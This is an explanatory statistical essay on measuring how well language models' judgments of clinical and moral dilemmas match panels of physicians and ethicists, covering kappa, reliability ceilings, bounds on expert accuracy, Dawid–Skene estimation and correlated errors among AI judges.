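In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the panel's votes. Chandak and colleagues also report the entropy of the votes, which is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 for an even split. The median was 0.855, which corresponds to a vote of 18 to 7. In a quarter of the cases the vote was 22 to 3 or more lopsided, and in another quarter it was 16 to 9 or closer.

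The researchers then gave the cases to 12 language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, asking each model ten times per case with settings that allow its answers to vary. Eleven of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers tested in July 2026, did so on 92%.

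The models were about as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians as on the others. The correlation between a model's variability and the physicians' disagreement averaged −0.005. In another test on three models, paraphrasing the morally important sentences changed fewer than 9% of answers on average, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. Reversing the content of those sentences, for example by making a patient refuse a treatment instead of wanting it, changed 23%.

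Because the models were so consistent, asking one model repeatedly won't reproduce the spread of expert opinion, even though the models' written explanations usually discussed values on both sides. This consistency doesn't necessarily mean that the models were right, since a physician with one fixed set of priorities would be just as consistent.

Chandak and colleagues also estimated what those priorities were. They labeled each option by whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or does not affect (0) four values: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For case $i$, they modeled the probability $p_i$ that someone chooses the first option as

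$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_{i,v}$$

where $\Delta_{i,v}$ is the first option's label for value $v$ minus the second option's, and $w_v$ is the weight the person gives to that value. They converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Autonomy had a share of 44% for the physicians taken together, but individual physicians ranged from 17% to 81%. Among the original 12 models, it ranged from 6% for GPT-5.2 to 31% for Gemini 3 Pro. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the pooled physicians, over all four values, than 95% of individual physicians were.

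The range in the physicians' weights suggests that they disagreed partly because they had different values. But each physician's weights come from only 50 single answers, so some of the range must be noise. The results also depend on how the options are labeled. When physicians relabeled them without seeing the original labels, the top-ranked value changed for half of the models.

The panel was a convenience sample, recruited mainly through academic medical centers. The researchers did not record who had formal training in ethics, so the physicians, though trained to judge clinical cases, may not be expert judges of moral questions.

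### Panels of ethicists

Studies in which several ethicists judge the same material are rarer and smaller. Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, had six ethicists grade GPT-4's answers to eight vignettes. The average grade was 4.1 out of 5, with the highest marks for clarity and the lowest for depth and acceptability. The intraclass correlation was 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.71.

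The abstract does not specify whether 0.54 is the reliability of one ethicist or of the six ethicists' average. If it is for one ethicist, the standard conversion puts the average's reliability at about 0.88, which would make the average a good measure. If it is for the average, one ethicist's reliability is only about 0.16.

In either case, the coefficient measures how much these ethicists agreed when grading a model's answers. Two people who disagree about what to do in a case can still agree that an answer is clear or shallow. The coefficient may be low partly because most of the grades were high.

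Clinical ethics consultants, who advise hospital staff on difficult cases, would be an obvious alternative panel. *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* found that a consultation team reasoned differently from the clinicians who had sought its advice, but this does not show how much consultants agree with one another.

### Why the choice of cases matters so much

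Physicians sometimes agree more than they did on ValuePrism. Mugu (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, had five physicians answer 44 yes-or-no questions about patient autonomy, and their kappa was 0.77. One question was whether an ambulance team should take a 79-year-old man with chest pain to the hospital even though he is alert, knows where he is, and refuses treatment. Another was whether a surgeon can go ahead with necessary but non-urgent surgery on a nine-year-old girl's broken elbow when only her teacher is present.

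Established rules about consent largely answer such questions, and ValuePrism removed cases of this type. Its automated screening required a balanced conflict that accepted guidelines did not settle. Physicians then reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60, often because the patient's capacity to decide, or a relative's authority to decide for them, resolved the dilemma. The other study mostly kept the kind of case that ValuePrism removed, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.77 is little evidence of which physicians were the better judges.

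To see how strong the effect can be, suppose someone added 50 clear cases to ValuePrism's 50, the same physicians agreed unanimously on all the new cases, and each option was correct in half of them. Pairwise agreement would rise from 62% to 81%, and kappa from 0.24 to 0.62. The panel would move from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, even though the physicians' answers to the original 50 cases stayed the same.

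Agreement depends on the question asked as well as the case. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026), three annotators labeled 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should report a friend who bullies students. The paper does not describe the annotators as ethicists, but it is useful here because the same people answered several questions about the same cases. Their kappa was 0.92 on which option was better for the person described (in this example the friend, who benefits from silence), but 0.32 on what to do. The latter rose only to 0.36 after they had read the consequences of each option.

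| Raters | Cases and question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians (Chandak and colleagues) | 50 clinical dilemmas screened for balance: what to recommend | 0.24 |
| 3 annotators (Shafiei and colleagues) | 100 everyday dilemmas: what to do | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| 5 physicians (Mugu) | 44 patient-autonomy cases: yes or no | 0.77 |
| 3 annotators (Shafiei and colleagues) | The same 100 dilemmas: who benefits | 0.92 |

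The annotators agreed almost perfectly on who would benefit, so careless reading can't explain most of their disagreement over the moral question of what to do.

Even on clear cases, two groups can each look like a dependable panel and still disagree with each other. In Mugu's study, three language models agreed with each other about as well as the physicians did, with a kappa of 0.73, but their kappas with the physicians' majority were only 0, 0.14 and 0.32. Part of the disagreement came from the wording of the questions. Gemini's first answer was that the surgeon could operate on the nine-year-old because surgery was in her interest. When the question explicitly asked whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority, its answer was no.

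### Would the same expert give the same answer again?

There is very little test-retest data on ethicists, meaning repeated answers from the same people to the same cases. The PhilPapers survey offers a crude substitute, because some philosophers took it in both 2009 and 2020. Among them, the lead of "switch" over "don't switch" in the trolley case shrank by about 12 percentage points. One person can reduce the lead by at most two votes, so at least about 6% of them must have changed their answer. The true share could be much higher, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. These changes are not necessarily noise, because some philosophers may have changed their minds for good reasons over the eleven years.

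A split vote is hard to interpret when each panel member has judged the case only once. The physicians voted 18 to 7 on one ValuePrism case, for example. Perhaps all 25 had firm views and would vote the same way a month later. Or perhaps they all leaned the same way, and each had a 28% chance of choosing the other option on any given day. Both possibilities predict about the same vote, and therefore about the same kappa. But if the physicians judged the case again, all of them would repeat their answer if their views were firm, and only about 60% would if they were just leaning. Repeating a dozen of the 50 cases a few weeks later would have been enough to tell these extremes apart.

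## What is the highest score a perfect model could get?

Suppose each of the physicians who voted 18 to 7 has only a leaning, and picks the favored option 72% of the time. Two of them then agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). A model that always picks the favored option matches any one physician 72% of the time and the majority of the 25 about 99% of the time. It agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other because its choice is always the same. It still can't match every vote, because the physicians' choices vary.

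The *agreement ceiling* is the highest score a perfect model could get against an imperfect panel label. For ratings on a scale, researchers can calculate it from the raters' reliability.

### A rating as a true score plus an error

*Classical test theory*, which psychologists developed for mental tests, treats rater $j$'s rating of item $i$ as a sum:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The *true score* $T_i$ is the average rating the item would get from the whole population of raters. The errors $\varepsilon_{ij}$ average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. "Error" here means anything that moves one rater's score away from the population's average, including a considered difference of values.

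With variance $\sigma_T^2$ for the true scores and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for the errors, the reliability of a single rater (the intraclass correlation) becomes

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Averaging $k$ raters leaves the true score unchanged but divides the variance of their independent errors by $k$. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

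The last expression is the *Spearman–Brown formula*, after the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown.

Suppose ethicists rate how wrong various acts are, with a true-score variance of 3 and an error variance of 7. One ethicist's ratings have a reliability of 3/(3 + 7) = 0.30. The average of six ethicists' ratings has a reliability of 3/(3 + 7/6) = 0.72.

Such numbers are realistic for subjective ratings. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) asked people how strongly properties such as pleasantness apply to a concept. Reliability ranged from 0.24 to 0.40 for a single rater and from 0.72 to 0.84 for the average of eight raters.

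Wong and Paritosh checked the Spearman–Brown formula by having new people rate the WordSim-353 word pairs in two rounds. The averages of 13 ratings per pair from each round agreed with a reliability of 0.94, close to what the formula predicted from only two ratings per pair.

### Three reference values

If two judges measure the same true score with independent errors, the only thing their ratings have in common is the true score, so the covariance of the ratings is $\sigma_T^2$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

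$$r_{AB} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_A\,\sigma_B} = \sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

Judges $A$ and $B$ can each be one expert, a panel's average or a model. A perfect judge always returns the true score, so its reliability is 1. A *human-like judge* is exactly as noisy as one expert.

| Comparison | Correlation | With $\rho_1$ = 0.30 and six raters |
|---|---|---|
| One expert against another | $\rho_1$ | 0.30 |
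| Human-like judge against the panel's average | $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_k}$ | 0.46 |
| Perfect judge against the panel's average | $\sqrt{\rho_k}$ | 0.85 |

Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.60 with the average of the six ethicists. That is twice the correlation between two ethicists and above the human-like value of 0.46, but well below the 0.85 a perfect model could get. Dividing 0.60 by 0.85 corrects for the panel's noise and gives an estimated correlation of 0.71 between the model and the true scores. The correlation with the true scores is 0.55 for one ethicist ($\sqrt{0.30}$), 0.68 for the average of two and 0.75 for the average of three.

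The result therefore supports the claim that the model is less noisy than a typical expert. Its ratings follow average expert opinion about as closely as the average of two or three experts does. It is still noisier than the panel of six, and may be noisier than some individual ethicists.

To support this claim, a model has to beat the human-like value. A model that scored 0.40 against the panel's average would exceed the 0.30 agreement between experts but still be noisier than one expert, because an average is easier to agree with than an individual.

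Each expert must also be compared with an average that excludes their own ratings. Each ethicist supplies a sixth of the panel's average, so a member's correlation with it is 0.65 in this example, which would seem to beat the model's 0.60. Against the average of the other five, the same member scores only 0.45. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each rater with the average of the others. It reports that figure alongside the ceiling for a perfect model, so readers can compare the models with both.

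### Why agreement between experts is not a ceiling

Researchers have often assumed that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same idea in journal articles, university lectures and textbook authors' slides.

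A perfect model would correlate more strongly with an expert than two experts correlate with each other, because the comparison would contain only one expert's noise instead of two. With a single-rater reliability of 0.30, two experts correlate at 0.30, but a perfect model would correlate with one expert at 0.55.

Richie and colleagues showed by simulation that a model can agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Two artificial annotators gave yes-or-no labels to 100 cases. They chose at random, but for each case both had the same probability of saying yes. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.16. The model learned which answer was likelier for each case and always gave it. In further simulations, models could still exceed the agreement between annotators when the annotators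 had different thresholds for saying yes. Models could fall below it when they lacked information that the annotators used.

The mistake has had practical consequences. According to Richie and colleagues, researchers collected new ratings for a word-similarity test called SimLex-999 because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older tests such as WordSim-353. But Wong and Paritosh put the reliability of WordSim-353's 13-rater averages at 0.95, so a perfect model could have scored about 0.97, and the test could still distinguish better models from worse ones.

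*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) ranked 21 survey questions by how much real respondents' answers differed with ideology. When the researchers split the respondents in half at random, the two halves' rankings correlated at 0.35 on average. One model's ranking correlated more strongly with a half's ranking, at 0.47, because the model's predictions contained no sampling noise.

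### The same values for weighted kappa

Many studies report kappa instead of a correlation. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derived the three reference values for *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the squared distance between the two scores. It is approximately

$$\kappa \approx r \cdot \frac{2\sigma_M\sigma_Y}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_Y^2 + (\mu_M - \mu_Y)^2}$$

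where $r$ is the correlation between the model's scores and the panel's average, $\mu_M$ and $\mu_Y$ are their means, and $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_Y$ are their standard deviations. The fraction equals 1 when the means and spreads match, and is smaller otherwise, so constant harshness lowers kappa but not the correlation. For a perfect judge with the right mean and spread, the ceiling is again about $\sqrt{\rho_k}$.

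To test the derivation, Uto simulated 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10 and had two artificial raters grade them with random errors. The table gives the average kappas over 100 repetitions at each of three noise levels.

| Standard deviation of raters' errors | One rater against the other | Human-like value | Predicted ceiling | Perfect judge's actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
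| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The predicted ceiling was only about 0.01 too high. As noise increased, agreement between raters fell much faster than the ceiling did, so agreement is most misleading as a guide to the ceiling on tasks where people disagree a lot, such as judging hard moral cases.

Uto then applied the formulas to real essays by English learners, each scored by two trained raters. Averaged over six qualities such as grammar and vocabulary, the raters' kappa with each other was 0.50, the human-like value was 0.58 and the ceiling was 0.82. A standard scoring model reached 0.54, which is below the human-like value, so it was noisier than a single human rater. Compared only with the raters' agreement, it could have appeared to beat human performance.

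### A model that beat most of its raters

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) provides a stronger result, based on 130 recordings of English learners. About 80 trained raters had graded the speakers' fluency. One rater's reliability was 0.371, and that of the 80-rater average was 0.979. With these values, the formulas give a correlation with the average of 0.60 for a single rater, close to the 0.62 that Uehara measured, and 0.99 for a perfect judge.

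Uehara's system combines five measurements of the speech, such as the length of pauses, with a fluency score from a language model. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with the average rating, which was higher than 81% of the raters' correlations with the average of their colleagues, though the best rater reached 0.88. The raters' mean correlation was 0.62 but their median was 0.73, so the "single human" in the title is easier to beat than a typical rater.

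Uehara interprets this to mean that the system is at least as trustworthy as one trained human, but less trustworthy than the whole panel. Even "trustworthy" may be too generous, because by this standard a program that mostly measures pauses and speed judges logic better than a trained human. The five measurements alone, which ignore what the speaker is saying, correlated at 0.69 with the average rating for how *logical* the speeches were. A single rater's correlation with the average was at most 0.62 on any of the ten qualities graded.

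This is probably because fluent speakers tended to get higher marks for everything. When Uehara controlled for the raters' overall scores, the correlation with logic became slightly negative. A model could likewise predict a panel's moral ratings by detecting something that usually accompanies wrongness, such as violent wording. Its errors would be small on average, but it might fail on the cases where the wording is misleading.

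### Reliability or its square root?

Papers differ in which number they report as the ceiling. Kolling et al. and Wan et al. use the square root of the panel's reliability. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports the correlation between two independent groups of raters, and *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) uses the correlation between two halves of its human data.

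A perfect model's expected correlation with the panel's average is the square root of the panel's reliability, $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. The reliability itself is the expected correlation between two separate panels of the same size, since $\sqrt{\rho_k \cdot \rho_k} = \rho_k$. In the example, a second panel of six ethicists would correlate with the first at 0.72. A perfect model would correlate with it at 0.85, which is higher because the second panel's ratings contain noise too.

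The confusion arises partly because the reliability is the correct ceiling for a different score, the share of variance a model explains, which is the square of its correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (Van Bree et al., 2025) reviewed the literature and concluded that the mistaken reading, which treats the reliability as the ceiling for the correlation itself, is the most common one. This mistake makes models look closer to perfect than they are. If the reliability is 0.72, a correlation of 0.60 appears to be 83% of the maximum, but it is only 71% of the correct ceiling, 0.85.

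Researchers who estimate reliability by splitting the panel in half can set the ceiling too low if they use the correlation between the halves without correcting it. Each half has only half the raters, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full panel. For six ethicists it would be about 0.56, and the model that scored 0.60 would appear to have passed the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula with $k = 2$ converts 0.56 to a full-panel reliability of 0.72, and the square root of 0.72 gives a ceiling of 0.85.

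In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model predicted from images how safe people would judge places to be. The correlation between halves was 0.356, the corrected reliability was 0.525 and the ceiling was roughly 0.73. The model's correlation of 0.262 was about 74% of the correlation between halves but only about 35% of the ceiling.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

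The share of a panel that answers "permissible" is an average of ones and zeros, so the same formulas apply to it, with kappa used as the single-rater reliability. The kappa of 0.244 among the 25 ValuePrism physicians implies a reliability of 0.89 for their vote shares and a ceiling of 0.94 for a model that predicts those shares. Although the physicians' agreement is low, their vote shares can still measure fairly precisely how physicians in general would divide.

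Matching the majority's answer is a different task, and Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient for the reliability of majority votes. The highest possible score depends on how divided ethicists are on each case. If 55% of all ethicists would keep the promise to the dying man, a model that always gave the majority view among all ethicists would match the majority answer of a random panel of five only 59% of the time. If 80% would keep it, the model would match the panel 94% of the time. A perfect model would therefore score much lower on evenly balanced dilemmas than on those where a large majority of ethicists agree.

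### When the calculated ceiling is wrong

Estimates of a small panel's reliability are themselves uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compares language models' ratings with workers' ratings averaged by occupation, reports a correlation of 0.049 between random halves of the workers. That correlation implies a ceiling of about 0.30, but the interval around it implies ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40. The paper describes its ceiling as dependent on assumptions, not universal. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026), a blog post that derives the split-half method, warns that the estimate is biased and can be unreliable when the halves barely correlate. The blogger's lab typically used the method with hundreds of images and about 50 measurements of each, far more data than most panels of ethicists provide.

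A model's own inconsistency lowers the score it can reach. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounted for this by multiplying the human reliability by the measured agreement among ten separately trained versions of each model, then taking the square root.

The ceiling can also be too low when the goal is to predict one particular panel. If the physicians who split 18 to 7 all had firm views, a model that had learned those views could predict their vote exactly, but the formula counts their disagreement as noise. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for brain recordings. When people's brains respond to the same stimulus in consistently different ways, a common estimator treats those differences as noise and underestimates how well a model could predict the group's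 average. The formula is still appropriate for claims about physicians in general, because a different 25 physicians would have had different views.

A model trained on the panel's own answers can also score above the ceiling, because it can copy the panel's errors. A score above the ceiling is therefore a reason to check for leaked answers or a poor reliability estimate before crediting the model with unusual ability.

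### Average opinion and moral truth

The most important limitation is that the true score is defined as the average opinion of the rater population, which may differ from the hidden correct answer. Individual Psychometrics' textbook chapter *Reliability* calls the term "something of a misnomer" because averaging does not remove persistent errors.

Shared error even makes a panel look more reliable, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose only 2 of the 3 units of variance in the ethicists' true scores come from real differences in how wrong the acts are. The other 1 comes from mistakes that ethicists in general make, such as being misled by the same wording, and is unrelated to how wrong the acts are. Those mistakes raise one ethicist's reliability from 2/9, or 0.22, to 0.30.

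The ethicists' shared mistakes also lower the score of a model that doesn't make them. Uto acknowledges that the real ceiling may be lower than the calculated one if raters are biased in the same direction. Here, a model that judged the wrongness of every act correctly would correlate at only 0.69 with the average of the six ethicists ($\sqrt{2/4.17}$, where 4.17 is the variance of the panel's average). With an unlimited number of ethicists, its correlation would rise only to 0.82. A model that reproduced the profession's average opinion, mistakes included, would score 0.85 against the panel of six and would appear to be the better judge.

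## Can fallible experts' answers show that a model is more accurate than they are?

Xu and colleagues compare a model with experts on accuracy rather than on agreement with the panel label. They derive an upper limit on the average panel member's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's, using only the answers given and without knowing which are correct. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average member. Claims about the best expert or the whole panel need other tests.

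### An upper limit on the experts

Each item has only one correct answer, so experts who seldom agree can't usually be right. To quantify this, Xu and colleagues assume that learning that one expert is right never makes it less likely that another is. This assumption is plausible because some items are easier than others and experts with similar backgrounds tend to succeed on the same ones.

Let $p_i$ be expert $i$'s accuracy and $a_{ij}$ the share of items on which experts $i$ and $j$ agree. Then

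$$a_{ij} \;\ge\; P(\text{both right}) \;\ge\; p_i\,p_j$$

The first step holds because two experts who are both right agree, and they may also agree on a mistake. The second step is the assumption. The inequality also holds when an expert is paired with himself, since $a_{ii} = 1$. Averaging over all $K^2$ pairs turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy $\bar p$, so

$$\bar p \;\le\; U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)\,a}{K}}$$

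where $a$ is the pairwise agreement between different experts. The five ethicists in the running example have a pairwise agreement of 0.54, which gives a limit of $\sqrt{0.632}$, or 0.795. Their true average accuracy is 0.70.

Including the self-pairs raises the limit, especially for small panels. Xu and colleagues also use a version without them, $\sqrt{a}$, which is not guaranteed to hold. For example, an expert who is always right and one who tosses a coin agree half the time, so this version limits their average accuracy to 0.707, but their actual average is 0.75. With the self-pairs, the limit is 0.866, which is above the actual average.

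### A lower limit on the model

The second assumption concerns the items on which the panel label is wrong. On those items, the model must give the right answer at least as often as it repeats the panel's mistake. Xu and colleagues call this mild, because even random guessing satisfies it. It follows that

$$P(\text{match}) = P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{same mistake}) \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{only the model right}) = \text{model's accuracy}$$

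The model's accuracy is therefore at least $L$, the share of items on which it matches the panel label. In the running example, the always-right model matches the label on eight dilemmas out of ten, so its lower limit is 0.80, slightly above the ethicists' 0.795.

Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten crowdworkers picked the most common color or shape in each of 100 images containing 20 to 40 objects. They were right 84% of the time on color and 54% on shape. When one crowdworker was right, another was right 85% of the time on color and 59% on shape, so the first assumption held. On the shape images that the crowd's majority got wrong, a weak image-recognition model was right 58% of the time and a stronger one 89%, so the second assumption held too.

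These models had learned from computer-generated images, which gave them little opportunity to pick up the crowdworkers' habits. A language model learns from human writing, including writing by ethicists, so the second assumption is much less safe for moral questions.

### How confident can the conclusion be?

A study observes agreement on only $N$ items, so both limits need a margin for sampling error. Xu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which restricts how far an average of $N$ independent results can stray from its expected value. They choose margins $t_u$ and $t_l$ that use up the whole gap between the two limits:

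$$L_N - t_l = \sqrt{U_N^2 + t_u}$$

The model is then more accurate than the average member with a confidence of at least

$$1 - e^{-2N t_u^2} - e^{-2N t_l^2}$$

The table applies this to a made-up case. Two experts agree on 62.2% of two-option dilemmas, which corresponds to the ValuePrism physicians' kappa of 0.244 if both options are equally common. The experts are equally accurate and err independently, so each is right about 75% of the time. The model is always right, and the observed agreement rates equal their expected values. The figures are not an estimate of physicians' accuracy.

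| Experts | Upper limit on average expert | Perfect model's match with the majority | Dilemmas for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.840 | Impossible by this method |
| 5 | 0.835 | 0.893 | About 1,400 |
| 7 | 0.822 | 0.927 | About 430 |
| 25 | 0.798 | 0.996 | About 120 |

With three experts, the majority is wrong so often that even a perfect model cannot match it often enough, however many dilemmas the study includes. Larger panels help because the majority becomes more accurate and the self-pairs matter less. ValuePrism has 25 physicians but only 50 cases, so a perfect model would reach a confidence of about 59%.

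Part of the difficulty comes from the method, because a simpler upper limit on the experts' average accuracy is never higher than $U$ and requires no assumption about the experts. On any item, the share of experts who are right cannot exceed the share who chose the most popular answer. The experts' average accuracy therefore cannot exceed the average rate at which they chose the most popular answer, counting each expert's own vote. For the five ethicists, this limit is 0.74, compared with 0.795 for $U$.

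In the table's example, the simpler limit for three experts is 0.811. A perfect model would exceed it, but a study would need about 3,100 dilemmas to show this. With five experts, the limit falls to 0.775 and the study would need about 1,400 dilemmas. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the difference on each item reduces that number to about 210, but the result still depends on the assumption about the model.

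The choice of limit also affects published results. Xu and colleagues examined the language model SemBERT, which judged whether one sentence follows from another and matched the majority of five annotators on 91.9% of 10,000 items. Using the limit without self-pairs, 0.879, they reported 99.99% confidence that SemBERT was more accurate than the average annotator. With the guaranteed limit, 0.904, the confidence falls to about 70%.

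### What shared error does to the method

Suppose a large panel of ethicists is unanimously wrong on 20% of dilemmas, perhaps because they all learned the same bad argument. On the other 80%, each is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. The average ethicist is right on 60% of all dilemmas. Two of them agree on 0.20 + 0.80 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 70%, so the upper limit is $\sqrt{0.70}$, or 0.837.

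The majority is wrong on all of the first group and right on nearly all of the second, so a perfect model matches it on 80% of dilemmas. That falls short of the 0.837 limit and only equals the simpler limit of 0.80. A model that copies the majority matches it every time and easily exceeds both limits.

The copier is 80% accurate, which is better than the average ethicist here, so the conclusion happens to be true. But the method estimates the copier's accuracy at 100%, because the copier repeats all of the panel's mistakes, which violates the second assumption.

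The conclusion can also be false. Suppose each ethicist is right 45% of the time on 40% of dilemmas and 90% of the time on the rest. The average ethicist is then right on 72% of dilemmas, but a large panel's majority is right on only 60%. The copier is also right on only 60%, yet it still clears the upper limit of 0.833. Xu and colleagues' method would therefore certify a model as more accurate than the average ethicist when it is 12 points less accurate.

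More votes would not help. If the unanimous answers in the first example were right, every vote would be the same, but the copier would be the perfect model, and the model that had been perfect would be wrong on 20% of dilemmas. Any calculation that uses only the votes must give the same result in both situations. Xu and colleagues note that their assumptions may fail if annotators collude, and they advise collecting some known answers where possible.

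### Estimating accuracy without known answers

An older method estimates each rater's accuracy separately, so it could in principle compare a model with individual experts. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where a patient's true response may be unavailable. Each rater has a *confusion matrix*, which lists the probability of each answer the rater could give, for each possible correct answer. For example, a lenient ethicist might call 95% of permissible acts permissible, but also 30% of wrong ones.

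*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) writes the model as a product. If $h_{m,k,c}$ is the probability that rater $m$ answers $k$ when the correct answer is $c$, then the probability of a whole set of answers to one item is

$$P(k_1, \dots, k_M \mid c) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} h_{m,k_m,c}$$

The estimation goes in circles until the results settle:

1. Guess the correct answers, for instance by majority vote.
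2. Estimate every rater's confusion matrix as if the guesses were true.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item, and return to step 2.

Accurate raters gain influence in the third step. In the running example, ethicist A is right on 90% of dilemmas, B and C on 70% each, and D on 60%. If those were their true accuracies and their errors were independent, A would outweigh the other three when they all disagreed with A. A's vote would multiply the odds of A's answer by 9, while the other three votes together would multiply the odds of the opposing answer by only about 8.2.

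It may seem strange that accuracy can be estimated without an answer key. With two-option items, and raters who are equally accurate whichever option is correct, the reason is visible in the algebra. Independent errors imply

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three raters give three such equations for three unknown accuracies, and the solution for the first rater is

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

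Suppose an ethicist is right 90% of the time and two language models are each right 70% of the time, all independently. The ethicist agrees with each model on 66% of dilemmas, and the models agree with each other on 58%. The formula gives 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so it correctly puts the ethicist's accuracy at 90%. (Accuracies of 10% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method must also assume that the raters are usually right.)

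Now suppose the two models often make the same mistakes. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they agree with each other on 90% of dilemmas. The ethicist still agrees with each of them on 66%. The formula gives an accuracy of 68% for the ethicist and 95% for each model. A researcher who trusted these estimates would conclude that both models were much more accurate than the ethicist.

### Do raters really err independently?

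Language models don't make errors independently of one another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and scored their answers against the majority answer from 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. By a standard formula, nine votes with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

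Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on those items (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another data set (89.5% against 88.7%). Some of the models' "errors" may be mistakes in the human majority's answers, but Kohli found that models' errors overlapped to a similar degree on a task with a fixed answer key. People's errors overlapped too. By an estimate that treats the annotators as interchangeable, ten human answers to an item were worth roughly four to six independent ones.

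Better models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the study's main test, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The models come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using several leading models to check one another is therefore a poor substitute for independent evidence.

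The usual diagnostic checks also don't reliably reveal the problem. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence typically overestimated the share of ill patients these two tests would detect, with a median error of 9 percentage points and an error of about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. The most common graphical check identified the right pair only 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the other two tests, whose errors were independent, 65% of the time.

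Statisticians can instead model the dependence between raters' errors, as in *CARE* (2026) and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). This can help when only some raters share a mistake. But researchers don't always know whether such dependence exists, as Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023). *AGORA* (2026), which combines the scores of unequally reliable judges, acknowledges that its results contain any bias that all the judges share.

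### Cases with settled answers

Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating accuracy and shared mistakes from a small set of trusted answers. For moral questions, these answers might come from cases that established rules on consent clearly resolve, or cases where one option causes serious harm and benefits nobody. A model that gets these cases wrong is unlikely to be a good judge of harder ones.

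Passing settled cases is weaker evidence, because easy cases test different abilities from balanced dilemmas. Settled cases are also badly suited to checking Xu and colleagues' second assumption, which concerns only items that the panel gets wrong. If the panel's majority errs on 5% of settled cases, a set of 100 will contain about five such items. The model would have to be right on all five to rule out, at the usual 5% level, that it repeats the panel's mistakes more often than it corrects them. A coin flip would be right on all five about 3% of the time. With only four items, even a perfect score would not be enough, because a coin flip would match it about 6% of the time.

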